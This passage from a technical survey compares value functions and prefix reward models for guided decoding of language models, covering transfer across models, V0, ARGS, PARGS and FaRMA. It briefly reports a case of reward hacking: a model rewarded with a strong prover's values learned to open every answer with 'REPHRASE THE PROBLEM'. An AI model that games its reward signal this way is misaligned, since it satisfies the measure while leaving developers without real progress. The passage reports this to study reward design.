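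| Guided model | No guidance | Official model's values | Uncensored model's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 92.87% safe | 96.14% | 97.48% |
| Uncensored | 65.27% safe | 81.04% | 86.17% |

For the uncensored model, the borrowed values achieved about three quarters of the improvement that its own values achieved. For the official model, the borrowed values did slightly better than its own, though the difference amounts to fewer than three prompts. The uncensored model's values were therefore the better choice for both models, so in this test the quality of the training data mattered at least as much as whether the data came from the right model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the uncensored model's more varied responses made better training data. About 35 in every 100 of its responses were unsafe, against 7 from the official model, which supports this explanation because a value function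 learns to recognise danger from unsafe responses.

In *ReST-RL*, Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025) tested a larger change in ability. They used two rounds of reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to write code. Their training method drops problems on which all the model's attempts earn similar rewards, and starts some new attempts from the first lines of an earlier successful one. The model's score on APPS-500, a set of programming problems, rose from 0.118 to 0.565.

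Zhoubian and colleagues also trained value functions to predict the share of test cases that the finished program would pass. These guided a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial programs line by line, spends more samples on the branches with higher values, and returns the program with the highest value. They state that the value depends on the policy and normally train a new value function after training the model. To test whether this is necessary, they ran the final model with the value function trained for the original model.

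| Final model with | APPS-500 (code) | BigCodeBench (code) | MATH | Omni-MATH | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No value function | 0.565 | 0.476 | – | – | – |
| Old value function | 0.630 | 0.496 | 0.862 | 0.246 | 0.480 |
| New value function | 0.642 | 0.506 | 0.872 | 0.256 | 0.490 |

The old value function achieved 84% of the new one's improvement on APPS-500 and two thirds of it on BigCodeBench. Retraining added 0.010 to 0.012 on each of the five benchmarks. Each difference is small enough to be due to chance, but all five favor retraining, as theory predicts. The old function's predictions must have been far too pessimistic, since it was trained on output from a model that rarely solved these problems, but it seems to have kept most of its ability to distinguish promising partial programs from poor ones.

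### Why selecting blocks is an easy test

The table below lists the conditions of each test.

| Test | Source of the values | Guided model | Same family | Decoding | Task | Compared with the guided model's own values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mudgal and colleagues | PaLM 2-XXS | PaLM 2-S | Yes | Not stated | Longer replies | No |
| Mudgal and colleagues | PaLM 2-XXS | PaLM 2-XS | Yes | Not stated | Helpfulness and harmlessness | No |
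| Mudgal and colleagues | PaLM 2-XXS | The same model after DPO | Yes | Blockwise selection | Helpfulness and harmlessness | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3B | Llama 1B and 8B | Yes | Blockwise beam search | Following instructions | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Official or uncensored Llama 8B | The other version | Yes | Blockwise beam search | Resisting jailbreaks | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 7B and 14B versions | Yes | Beam search, 4,096-token blocks | Competition mathematics | No |
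| Wang and colleagues | Other models (Math-Shepherd) | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | No | Beam search, 4,096-token blocks | Competition mathematics | Yes |
| Zhoubian and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | The same model after reinforcement learning | Yes | Tree search over lines | Code, mathematics, science | Yes |

In every test whose decoding method is known, the guided model wrote all the candidate blocks or lines, and the value function only chose among them. This limits the damage a bad value function can do. Choosing the best of K blocks can make any particular block at most K times as likely as before, so with K = 4 even a useless value function mostly returns ordinary text. Token-level guidance has no such limit. With λ = 5 and values between 0 and 1, it can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of 148 at every token.

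Block selection also uses the value function less often. The guided 1.5B model's responses averaged about 11,200 tokens, which is fewer than three blocks of 4,096. Token-level guidance would have used the value function thousands of times on the same response, and errors could have built up with each use. Longer blocks also bring each choice closer to the end of the response, where values depend less on the model. These experiments therefore support reusing a value function to rank blocks, but they provide almost no evidence about using one to change token probabilities in a model it was not trained for.

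Simple block selection compares continuations of the same prefix, so errors shared by all of them cancel out. Beam search also compares continuations of different prefixes, where these errors do not cancel, so a line of reasoning that the value function overrates can fill the beam. Value functions trained for other models still helped under beam search, which suggests that such errors were not severe in these tests.

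### A value function that failed on its own model

When a value function fails to improve a model it was not trained for, it may have been a poor value function even for its original model. In their reward-shaping paper, Wang and colleagues (not the group behind Value-Guided Search) trained a value function on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own responses, ten for each of 10,000 prompts. They still could not get controlled decoding to improve that model on a standard set of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The average reward fell as they increased λ, even at small values.

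Wang and colleagues tried several remedies. A different reward model stopped the decline, but the best result was only 0.06 above no guidance. Doubling the training data did not help, nor did changing the learning rate or network design. The same recipe had worked on Qwen3-8B, where controlled decoding raised the average reward from 2.76 to 3.09 on the same kind of prompts. They suggest that Llama's responses to the test prompts may have differed too much from its responses to the training prompts. If the value function had come from another model, the poor results on Llama would have looked like a clear failure of transfer.

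Liu and colleagues used the same Llama model and the same reward model, but with values from the 3B model. These values raised the reward by 12.75, whereas the guided model's own values lowered it in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different prompts, so the sizes of the changes are not comparable. Liu and colleagues also selected blocks, using a separate 1B language model as the value function, while Wang and colleagues selected individual tokens, using a smaller network that reads the base model's internal activations. No experiment has isolated which of these differences was responsible for the opposite results, but at least one of them mattered more than whether the values came from the model being guided.

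Whether a value function can transfer also depends on its input. A value function that takes text as input can score any model's output, but one that takes a model's activations cannot be applied directly to another model, because the second model's activations may differ in size and will encode information differently.

### When another model's values work better

So far the guided model's own values have been the standard that borrowed ones try to match. *Rewarding Progress* challenges that standard. The paper scores each step of a mathematical solution partly by its advantage, which is the change it makes to the probability of success:

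A(s, step) = V(s + step) − V(s)

The advantage comes from the prover, a separate policy that the paper uses to measure progress. The search ranks candidate steps by V_base + α · A_prover, where V_base is the base model's value after the step and α is a weight between 0.2 and 0.5. Because the prover's advantage is added to the base model's value, a developer would still need a value function for the base model.

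A prover can be too strong as well as too weak. If the base model begins by restating the question, a very strong prover would solve the problem with or without that step, so the step's advantage is zero. The same is true of most other steps. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model during training with a strong prover's values instead of its advantages. The model learned to open every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", because the prover was still likely to succeed after that step.

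The researchers tested three sizes of Gemma, Google's open-weight family, as provers for one another in a beam search on mathematics problems. The 9B model was the best prover for the 2B model, the 27B for the 9B, and the 9B for the 27B. Each base model gained more from another model's advantages than from its own, even the 27B model, whose best prover was a weaker model.

The other provers in these experiments were best-of-K policies, which sample K attempts from the base model and so do not require a second model. If the base model succeeds with probability v, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − v)^K. For K = 4, success rates of 5% and 10% become 18.5% and 34.4%, widening the gap from 5 points to about 16. Rates of 80% and 90% become almost indistinguishable, since both rise above 99.8%. For the 2B model, K = 4 gave better results than K = 2 or K = 32.

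*Rewarding Progress* explains these results with a theorem about a single small training update. The update multiplies the probability of each candidate step by exp(γ · (V_base + A_prover)) and rescales. This is the usual guidance rule with steps in place of tokens and a small λ, so the theorem also applies to weak guidance of a frozen model. It puts the gain in expected reward at no less than a constant times

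γ · E[Var(A_prover) + mean(A_prover · A_base)]

The variance and the mean are taken over the steps that the base model would propose at a given prefix. According to this formula, a good prover distinguishes clearly between those steps, and its assessment of which are better doesn't differ too strongly from the base model's.

However, the proof contains a sign error. At the point where it bounds the gain in terms of the prover's advantages, it swaps the old and new policies. A simple case shows that the result cannot be right as stated. Suppose the prover always succeeds after opening A and never after opening B, while the base model succeeds one time in a thousand after either. The prover's advantages vary widely, so the formula promises a substantial gain, but sending the base model to opening A achieves nothing. For small γ, the standard calculation gives a gain of

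γ · E[Var(A_base) + mean(A_prover · A_base)], summed over the steps of the response

The variance is now that of the base model's own advantages, and the prover contributes only through the second term. The prover helps if it agrees with the base model on average about which steps are better, and it helps more when its advantages vary more widely. This still fits the experiments, because a best-of-K prover always ranks steps in the same order as the base model, and a moderate K widens the differences between steps that rarely lead to success.

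### When to expect transfer

The same calculation gives a condition for borrowing a value function outright. If the borrowed values are the only score, the first term disappears, and weak guidance raises the expected reward when

E[mean(A_borrowed · A_own)] > 0, summed over the steps of the response

A_own refers to the model being guided, and the average is over the prefixes that model writes and the continuations it would consider. Borrowed values therefore help if they tend to favour continuations from which the guided model does better. The two-model example violated this condition at the opening, because each model did better after a different opening. At larger λ the condition is no longer sufficient, because the sizes of the errors also matter and guidance changes how the rest of the response will go.

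Related models probably satisfy the condition on most tasks. A contradiction in a proof or a bug in a program makes success less likely for nearly any model that continues from it, and a harmful opening makes a harmful response more likely from nearly any model. Values should diverge most where success depends on a skill that only one model has. A difficult but elegant approach may be the best choice for a 14B model but fail when a 1.5B model tries it. This difference would explain part of the weak result at 14B, although no experiment has tested this explanation directly.

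A developer who has trained the base model further, or moved to a somewhat different size in the same family, can therefore expect an old value function to remain useful for selecting blocks on the same task. When researchers compared old and new value functions within a family, the old one achieved between two thirds and all of the new one's improvement. The case for retraining is stronger if the new model is much more capable, comes from another family or writes in a very different style, or if the developer wants to use token-level guidance with a large λ.

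The condition also suggests a test that takes much less computation than retraining. A developer could take 300 prefixes written by the new model, sample four continuations of each, and have the new model finish every continuation eight times. These 9,600 completions would show whether the old value function tends to give higher scores to the continuations that turn out better. The reward-shaping paper used 100,000 responses to train its unsuccessful value function for Llama, and Value-Guided Search used 2.5 million. Running the same test on the original model would show whether a poor result comes from the transfer or from a value function that never worked well.

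## Value models that are told which model they guide

A value function that reads only text gives a prefix the same score whichever model will finish it. A developer can remove this limitation without retraining for each model by adding a description of the model as a second input, so that V(prefix) becomes V(description of the model, prefix). To use this policy-conditioned value function with a new base model, the developer changes the description and keeps the value function's weights the same.

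The description of the guided model has to be short, and it has to work for models that did not exist when the value model was trained. A name or parameter count reveals little about what a new model can do, so the published methods describe the model with examples of its own outputs.

### Describing a model by its past results

*V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model by a list of 256 prompts and whether the model answered each one correctly. The value model, also called V0, takes this list and a new prompt and outputs the probability that the language model will answer the new prompt correctly.

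First, a frozen embedding model converts each prompt into 1,024 numbers that reflect its meaning. An adapter then rearranges these into 1,008 features, so that each position describes the same property of every prompt, like a column in a spreadsheet. Finally, TabPFN, an existing network for making predictions from small tables, receives the 256 rows with their outcomes and predicts the outcome of the new row. Only the adapter needs training. A developer can assess a different model by replacing the 256 outcomes.

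During training, V0 could lower its loss by predicting the average of the 256 outcomes and ignoring the new prompt. This works fairly well because strong models answer most prompts correctly and weak models answer few. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second loss, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference between V0's scores for two prompts, one that the model solved and one that it failed. An error that affects all of a model's prompts equally cancels in that difference, so V0 can lower this loss only by telling the prompts apart.

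The data came from three language models during reinforcement learning on mathematics. The researchers saved about 247 checkpoints of each model, treated every checkpoint as a separate policy, and estimated its success rate on each prompt from ten attempts. The table compares V0 with an ordinary value model retrained after every step. It shows the probability that a prompt the checkpoint usually solves gets a higher score than one it usually fails, so random guessing would give 0.5.

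| Model | V0, prompts may repeat from training | Ordinary value model, same prompts | V0, new prompts | Ordinary value model, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

Much of V0's apparent accuracy therefore came from prompts it had already seen with other checkpoints. On new prompts, it is moderately accurate, while the ordinary value model is close to chance. V0's accuracy also depends heavily on the length of the list. In a separate comparison, the figure was 0.54 with 32 prompts, 0.71 with 256 and 0.73 with 512.

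In a second measure, V0 compared two checkpoints on the same new prompt, and 80 to 90% of the time it picked the one more likely to succeed. But V0 could do well on both measures without knowing a model's specific strengths. It could rank the prompts using one difficulty estimate for each prompt, and the checkpoints using one estimate of overall ability for each model. A large reward model that received the prompt but no information about the policy scored between 0.54 and 0.69 on the first measure, though on a different selection of prompts. Guidance requires recognising when one model does better after opening A and another after opening B, which neither measure isolates.

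The results in the table also come from models that supplied V0's training data. To test V0 on unfamiliar models, Zhang and colleagues trained it on weaker architectures and applied it unchanged to stronger ones. They report that its ranking accuracy remained stable.

V0 can help allocate computation in two ways. The first is routing, which sends each prompt to the most suitable of several models. With a fleet of 11 models and 12 benchmarks, V0 gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than two earlier routers. The second is budgeting in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. The model learns nothing from a group in which every response succeeds or every response fails, so the trainer can use V0's forecasts to give more attempts to prompts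 where a mixture is likely. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, accuracy was 41.0% with equal budgets, 44.6% with budgets based on success rates from the previous pass through the data, and 50.2% with V0's forecasts. On four other benchmarks, the difference between the last two methods ranged from −0.5 to +2.8 points.

### Checking the forecast against real attempts

V0 can be wrong about an unusual prompt. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, therefore treat its output as a prior, a starting estimate that evidence can override. The application is again reinforcement learning, where the algorithm needs to know the model's expected reward on a prompt in order to judge whether a response was better than usual. GRPO estimates this from a group of perhaps 16 responses. V0.5 starts with four and combines their average with V0's forecast:

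estimate = w · (average of k attempts) + (1 − w) · forecast

w = D / (D + 1/k), where D = max(0, (average − forecast)² − 1/k)

A success counts as 1 and a failure as −1. Chance can contribute at most 1/k to the variance of the average, so D measures the disagreement that chance does not easily explain. With four attempts, V0.5 relies on the forecast alone if the forecast is within 25 percentage points of the observed success rate. If V0 forecasts 80% and one attempt in four succeeds, w is 0.79 and the combined estimate is 36%. The disagreement also triggers further attempts, up to 16.

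In training runs with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, V0.5 did better than GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks, by more than 10% on some of them. It also did better with fixed groups of four or eight than GRPO did with 16, but training failed to converge with groups of one or two. The forecast may not account for all of the improvement, because Zhang and colleagues used more prompts per update when the groups were smaller, to keep computation equal, and applied a small KL penalty to GRPO but none to V0.5.

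V0.5 needed a stronger version of V0 that took about 40 hours to train on 128 GPUs. A policy-conditioned value model replaces many small training runs with one large one, which is worthwhile only if developers use it with many models.

### Conditioning on other attempts at the same prompt

V0 makes its forecast before the model has written anything, but guidance requires values for half-written responses. Zhang and colleagues argue that these values must also be conditioned on the model being guided. In their example, a 1.5B and a 4B model begin a problem about complex numbers with the same correct algebra, which reduces it to finding the point on a circle nearest to a given point. The 4B model then finds the geometric solution, while the 1.5B model switches to trigonometry and makes a mistake. The shared opening should therefore have a high value for the 4B model and a low value for the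 1.5B model. The paper does not report how often each model succeeds from that opening, so the example is only an illustration.

In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) predict values at every token. They used Qwen3-1.7B to generate 32 solutions to each of many mathematics problems and marked each solution right or wrong. They then trained a value function, built on the same model, to predict the outcome of a partial solution from its text and from other marked solutions to the same problem. These examples must exclude the solution being scored. Otherwise, the value function would copy its mark.

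The examples help by showing which final answer is correct, how this model tends to approach the problem, and where it goes wrong. To separate these effects, Manvi and colleagues trained another version that received the correct answer but no solutions. Its training loss remained higher, so the solutions provide useful information beyond the answer. Each doubling of the number of examples reduced the prediction loss on competition problems by about 10%.

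To measure token-level accuracy, Manvi and colleagues estimated the true value at nine positions in each of 16 solutions, using eight fresh continuations per position. The table shows the average squared error.

| Part of the solution | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The examples cut the error by more than half throughout. However, the ordinary value function was a weak baseline. In the middle third, it did worse than predicting 0.5 at every position, which gives an error of at most 0.25.

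The method is designed for credit assignment, or working out which tokens made a response succeed or fail. Manvi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with PPO on 1,024 responses, using the change in value from one token to the next as the training signal. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 9.5% to 29.3%, compared with 11.5% when the values came from the ordinary value function and 19.0% with GRPO. When the training signal came mainly from the final outcome, the examples made no clear difference (16.6% with them and 17.3% without). These results are encouraging for guidance, which also depends on small differences in value between neighbouring prefixes.

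The value function was trained and tested only on examples from Qwen3-1.7B, so it may have learned that model's behavior in its weights, as an ordinary value function does. Nobody has yet given it another model's solutions and checked whether its predictions shift to that model's success rates, so we don't know whether the method works for other models.

### Allowing for a different model without describing it

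Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, start from the same problem but do not give the scorer any information about the guided model. They split a process reward model's error into two parts. If model 1 supplied the training rollouts and model 2 is the one being guided, then for any prefix s

score(s) − V₂(s) = [score(s) − V₁(s)] + [V₁(s) − V₂(s)]

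The first bracket is the scorer's own error, which would remain even if the model stayed the same. The second is the true difference between the two models. On held-out data from the source models, the errors centred on zero. When a weaker 2B model finished the partial solutions, the scores were too high on average. In one of these tests, the partial solutions came from the existing collection, so the weak model wrote only the endings. This avoids a weakness in the calibration figures of Park and colleagues, where each model wrote its own partial solutions.

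BayesianPRM, the proposed remedy, attaches 20 small prediction heads to one 8B model. Another network learns from held-out data how to weight the heads for a given prefix. To counter overestimation, the method then multiplies each head's weight by exp(−prediction/0.05), which favours lower predictions. If two heads start with equal weight and predict 0.7 and 0.5, the combined prediction is about 0.504.

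This second step corrects for optimism in general. The size of the correction depends on how much the heads disagree, not on which model the method guides. If all 20 heads predict 0.7 because model 1 succeeds 70% of the time, the score stays at 0.7 even if model 2 succeeds 30% of the time. For a model stronger than the source, lowering the score would usually increase the error.

Qiao and colleagues tested the scorer with best-of-16 on four benchmarks that combine images and text. With InternVL3-8B, average accuracy was 51.8% for a single response, 54.3% for a majority vote, 55.0% for a standard process reward model and 56.5% for BayesianPRM. Removing the preference for lower predictions lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points on each benchmark. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a model from another family, BayesianPRM scored 53.1%, compared with 52.2% for both the standard process reward model and the majority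 vote. These gains are small, and results on individual benchmarks often varied by half a point or more between training runs.

In a further experiment, Qiao and colleagues supplied information about the guided model, InternVL3-8B, by relabelling the held-out fifth of the data with its own rollouts and using that data to train the network that weights the heads. The scores became much more accurate as probabilities, with their average squared error falling from 0.173 to 0.123, but best-of-16 accuracy rose only from 56.5% to 56.75%. This fits the earlier evidence that borrowed scores can be badly calibrated and still rank responses well.

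### What token-level guidance would require

None of these methods has been tested as token-level guidance for alignment. V0 and V0.5 estimate values only for prompts, in-context value learning is used for training, and BayesianPRM was used to select among finished responses. The V0 and V0.5 papers both leave estimating values for partial responses to future work.

Extending V0 would require examples of partial responses and their outcomes, because it is hard to predict how a model will continue a particular sentence from a record of solved prompts. Collecting a few hundred examples from each new model would take little compute, but V0 needs about 600 milliseconds to process a batch of eight. Scoring eight candidates at each of 500 tokens would therefore take five minutes. Scoring eight blocks at each of ten steps would take six seconds, so blockwise selection is the more realistic use.

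In-context value learning uses complete, scored responses to the current prompt as its examples, so the system would have to generate them before guidance could begin. With 30 such responses, the system could already return the highest-scoring one (best-of-30), and guidance would have to improve on it by enough to justify generating another response. At 500 tokens each, the 30 responses would also add 15,000 tokens of context. The system could process these once and store the result, but it would still have to read that result for every later prediction.

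The experiments with V0 and in-context value learning used right-or-wrong outcomes, but alignment rewards are usually graded. In-context value learning could handle graded rewards without a redesign, since its value function can output a probability for each of several reward ranges. A developer could also compute soft values from those probabilities, as Q♯ does.

The value function would also need training examples from many models, so that it learned to use the examples instead of memorising one model's behaviour. A direct test would be to hold a set of partial responses fixed, swap one model's examples for another's, and check whether the ranking of possible continuations changes in the right direction. If the ranking rarely needs to change, a text-only value function would guide just as well with less compute.

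## Reward models that score unfinished responses

A value function predicts how a particular model will finish a response. Other methods skip this prediction and score the unfinished response itself. They need no rollouts and no description of the base model, but the correct score is harder to define.

### A full-response reward model at every token

The simplest option is to take an ordinary reward model, trained on complete responses, and apply it to prefixes. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, do this at every token. For a prefix s and a candidate token z, they compute

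score(z) = log p(z | s) + w · r(s + z)

where the weight w plays the role of λ. Scoring the whole vocabulary would take tens of thousands of reward-model calls per step, so ARGS considers only the k tokens with the highest probability under the base model. The greedy version adds the candidate with the highest score to the response and repeats the process. The stochastic version draws a candidate with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where a higher temperature τ makes the choice more random. The main experiments used k = 10 and w = 1.5. With that weight, ARGS prefers a candidate whose reward is one point higher unless the base model considers it more than 4.5 times less likely.

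Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. With a fine-tuned 7B LLaMA model, greedy ARGS raised the average reward from about 5.75 to 6.87, but some improvement was almost guaranteed because the same reward model guided and graded the responses. GPT-4 rated the ARGS responses at least as good as those of greedy decoding in 64% of comparisons, but in only 54% against top-k sampling. The average reward fell when w, the weight on that same reward, was too large. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large w favours short-term reward, which would happen if high-scoring prefixes often led to worse complete responses.

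The ARGS paper describes its method as "model- and task-agnostic" because the reward model and the base model can differ in size and architecture. In its test of this claim, reward models with 125 and 350 million parameters guided base models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion, and ARGS beat greedy decoding throughout. All four models came from Meta's OPT family, so the test shows that ARGS works across model sizes but doesn't show whether it works across families.

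### What full-response training leaves open

ARGS relies on prefix scores, but Rashid and colleagues proved that the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses does not determine them. Their proof treats the reward as a sum of contributions from individual tokens. If a 100-token response has a reward of 3, each token could contribute 0.03, or the last token could contribute all 3. Both versions fit the preference data equally well, but the second gives ARGS no guidance until the final token.

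The theorem describes what the loss permits, but trained networks might still score prefixes sensibly. Nikulkov (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* by having reward models score only the first half of each response in a preference pair. Seven conventionally trained models identified the preferred response 48 to 60% of the time, compared with 84 to 94% for complete responses. A different training method raised the largest model's half-response accuracy from 60% to 89%. The first halves therefore contained useful information that the conventional models missed.

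The results on HH-RLHF are less clear. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that conventional reward models picked the eventual winner 57% of the time from the first five tokens and 60% from the first fifty. Training on prefixes raised the fifty-token figure to only about 65%, so the openings in this dataset may contain little information about which response will win.

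*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports a more favourable result. On 50 HH-RLHF prompts, an ordinary reward model's score after the first block had a correlation of 0.51 with its score for the full response. After the third block, the correlation was 0.97. Some of this correlation may come from differences between prompts, since a harmful question can lower the reward of almost any answer. These differences cancel out in guidance, which compares continuations of the same prompt. The third block may also have been close to the end of the response, which would raise the correlation.

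*Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) notes that a reward model may give a good partial response a lower score because it was cut off in the middle of a word. Token-level guidance mostly evaluates unfinished sentences, so it may favour tokens that make the text look complete.

### Training on prefixes with inherited labels

Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model on prefixes directly. Their method, Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling (PARGS), cuts both responses in a preference pair to the same length i and assumes that the prefix of the preferred response is also preferred. It then minimises the usual loss at each length:

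−log σ(r(first i tokens of the winner) − r(first i tokens of the loser))

Two 100-token responses could supply 100 pairs of equal-length prefixes. Rashid and colleagues sample enough pairs to make the training set 1.5 to 2 times its original size, and they found no further improvement at three times the original size. During generation, PARGS scores the top ten candidate tokens and samples one using the token-level rule.

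On summarisation with GPT2-large, PARGS achieved an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries 73% of the time. A separate reward model scored the outputs, so this is a fairer test than the one in *ARGS*. In dialogue with Llama-2-7B, the difference in average reward was only 0.09 and not statistically significant.

Xie and colleagues obtained the opposite result with a similar training method. When a conventional reward model guided Llama-3.2-3B with greedy ARGS, GPT-4 rated 56% of the responses at least as good as the unguided model's. With a reward model trained on inherited labels, the figure fell to 46%, and some of the text became repetitive, such as a recipe for scrambled eggs that ended with "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve."

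Xie and colleagues blame the inherited labels. They used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of human judges to pick the better of two five-token prefixes, and the choices matched the inherited labels less than 45% of the time. Their method, SP-PRM, therefore keeps a pair of prefixes only if a reference reward model ranks them the same way as the inherited label, and it gives more weight to pairs with a large score gap. SP-PRM raised the figure from 56% to 57% for greedy ARGS and from 68% to 74% for a beam search over blocks.

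The reference model in SP-PRM was trained on complete responses, so Rashid and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee about its scores for prefixes. The filter still helped, which suggests that these scores are less arbitrary in practice than the theorem allows. An inherited label can differ from human judgements and still be a correct forecast, because an unpromising opening can lead to a good response.

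### A different optimum at every length

PARGS does not sample from the optimal policy q, even if it fits the prefix labels perfectly. Let q_i be the policy that solves the KL-regularised problem for the first i tokens, with the prefix score as the reward:

q_i(prefix) ∝ p(prefix) · exp(λ · r(prefix))

Rashid and colleagues prove that the probability PARGS gives to the next token z after a prefix s of i − 1 tokens is proportional to

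q_i(s + z) / q_(i−1)(s)

The two terms in this ratio solve different problems and generally assign different probabilities to the first i − 1 tokens, so the ratio is generally not the ordinary next-token probability it would be if both terms came from the same policy. For example, q_i can give more probability to a low-scoring opening because an excellent token might follow it, while q_(i−1) does not take that token into account. Rashid and colleagues accept this mismatch to get a practical algorithm.

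The proof does not depend on how the reward model learned its scores, so the result applies to ARGS too. The two policies agree about the first i − 1 tokens only if every prefix s of that length satisfies

Σ over tokens z of p(z | s) · exp(λ · r(s + z)) = c · exp(λ · r(s))

where c is the same for all of these prefixes. The base model's soft values satisfy this condition with c = 1. Working backwards from complete responses shows that any other solution differs from the soft values only by a constant at each length, which has no effect on guidance. Token-level guidance therefore reproduces a single optimal policy only if its scores depend on the base model in the same way that soft values do.

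### The hidden policy in preference data

Prefix training also brings back a dependence on whoever finishes the response. Rashid and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward model, PARGS learns scores for which

σ(r(s₁) − r(s₂)) = P(a response that begins with s₁ beats one that begins with s₂)

The probability refers to the responses in the preference data, so it depends on how their writers continued each prefix. These writers may be people, other language models or both.

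In the two-model example, suppose model 1 wrote the data and judges choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. A response with opening A then beats one with opening B with probability 0.9 · σ(0.4) + 0.1 · σ(−0.6) ≈ 0.57, so PARGS scores A 0.30 higher than B, and the difference in plain value is 0.3. If model 2 wrote the data, the probability is 0.43 and PARGS scores A 0.29 lower, and the difference in plain value is −0.3. PARGS has therefore learned a close approximation of the plain value function of the model that wrote the data, without using any rollouts from the model it will guide.

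The match is less exact when rewards vary widely, because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens for large gaps. Single scores may also be unable to reproduce all the probabilities at once. Suppose s₁ leads to rewards of 4 or −4 equally often, s₂ always leads to 0, and s₃ always leads to 2. Then s₁ beats s₂ half the time, and s₂ beats s₃ 12% of the time. Scores that fit both probabilities imply that s₁ also beats s₃ 12% of the time, but the true figure is 44%, so training can only fit the three probabilities approximately.

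Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, give an example of the harm this dependence can cause. Three responses in a dataset begin with A. One is the best in the dataset and the other two are poor. Each is compared once with the same mediocre response, which begins with B. A therefore wins one comparison in three, and PARGS scores it 0.69 below B. That score would be reasonable for a base model that usually continues A as badly as the dataset does, but it would wrongly steer a model that continues A well towards B.

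Nikulkov's temporally coherent reward modelling trains the score at every token to predict the final score. He notes that the prediction assumes continuations like those in the training data, and so states the policy that the scores implicitly depend on. The first of the method's two added penalties is the squared difference between a prefix's score and the complete response's score, which is the CD-FUDGE loss with dataset responses in place of rollouts. The second penalises differences between the scores of neighbouring tokens, which resembles the Bellman training in CD-Q.

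To see how well these predictions generalize across datasets, Nikulkov trained a model on each of three preference datasets and tested each model on all three. The table shows how often each model identified the preferred response.

| Test data | First half, same training data | First half, other training data | Complete response, same training data | Complete response, other training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
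| HH-RLHF | 66% | 55–58% | 73% | 57–63% |
| Skywork | 85% | 67–71% | 92% | 73–83% |
| UltraFeedback | 76% | 67–71% | 82% | 72–75% |

Accuracy on the first halves of responses fell when the training data came from elsewhere. Most of this decline probably comes from differences in subject matter and in what the judges preferred. A decline would also be expected if the scores depend on who wrote the data, but accuracy on complete responses fell by a similar amount, and judging those doesn't require predicting how anyone will continue.

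Nikulkov also used a frozen model of this kind as the value function for training Llama 3.1 8B with PPO, and the results were comparable to those with a value function that learned during training. However, PPO with his settings tolerates errors in the value better than guidance does. It subtracts the value from the final reward, so errors add noise to the updates but leave their average direction unchanged, whereas in guidance they directly change which tokens the model writes.

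Direct comparisons of guidance methods give conflicting rankings. PARGS beat CD-FUDGE in Rashid and colleagues' experiments. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, CD-Q was the strongest token-level method according to GPT-4o-mini, while ARGS and PARGS did poorly on helpfulness. The paper attributes their weak results to the mismatch between full-response scores and prefixes in ARGS and to the inherited labels in PARGS. Differences between CD-FUDGE and CD-Q, or in how each group implemented controlled decoding, could also explain the conflict.

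### Scoring a prefix by its best completion

The 2025 paper by Rashid and colleagues proposes a target that depends on neither the base model nor the authors of the data. The method, FaRMA (Faster Reward Model for Alignment), gives a prefix the reward of its best possible completion. Searching every completion is impossible, so training enforces a condition on neighbouring tokens:

V(s) = max over tokens z of V(s + z)

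Applied repeatedly up to the end of the response, this condition makes V(s) equal the highest reward reachable from s. Training alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses and the loss

½ · (V(s) − max over z of V(s + z))²

on prefixes of preferred responses. To make the maximum affordable, the network outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary in a single call. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, no prefix scores higher than a prefix of the best response.

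They support the new target with an example in which controlled decoding appears to fail. After one opening, the base model earns a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and after another it always earns 4. The openings' values, or expected rewards, are therefore 0 and 4, so controlled decoding favours the second opening, although the best response begins with the first. They conclude that a value function should not depend on the model it is meant to improve.

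The example does not justify that conclusion. If the base model finishes without guidance, the opening worth 4 is the better choice. If guidance continues, the soft value of the risky opening exceeds 4 once λ is above about 0.34, so soft values lead to the best response while still depending on the base model. As λ increases, the soft value approaches the best-completion score if the base model gives the best completion some probability. At ordinary values of λ, the gap between the two can be large. If the base model would write the best completion one time in a million and every other completion earns much less, the soft value at λ = 5 is almost 2.8 points below the best-completion score.

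In the two-model example, this optimistic scoring gives opening A a score of 1 and opening B a score of 0.6 for any model, because those are the rewards of their best completions. The table gives model 2's expected reward at λ = 5. The last row is for a modified example in which model 2 produces the good ending after A only one time in a thousand.

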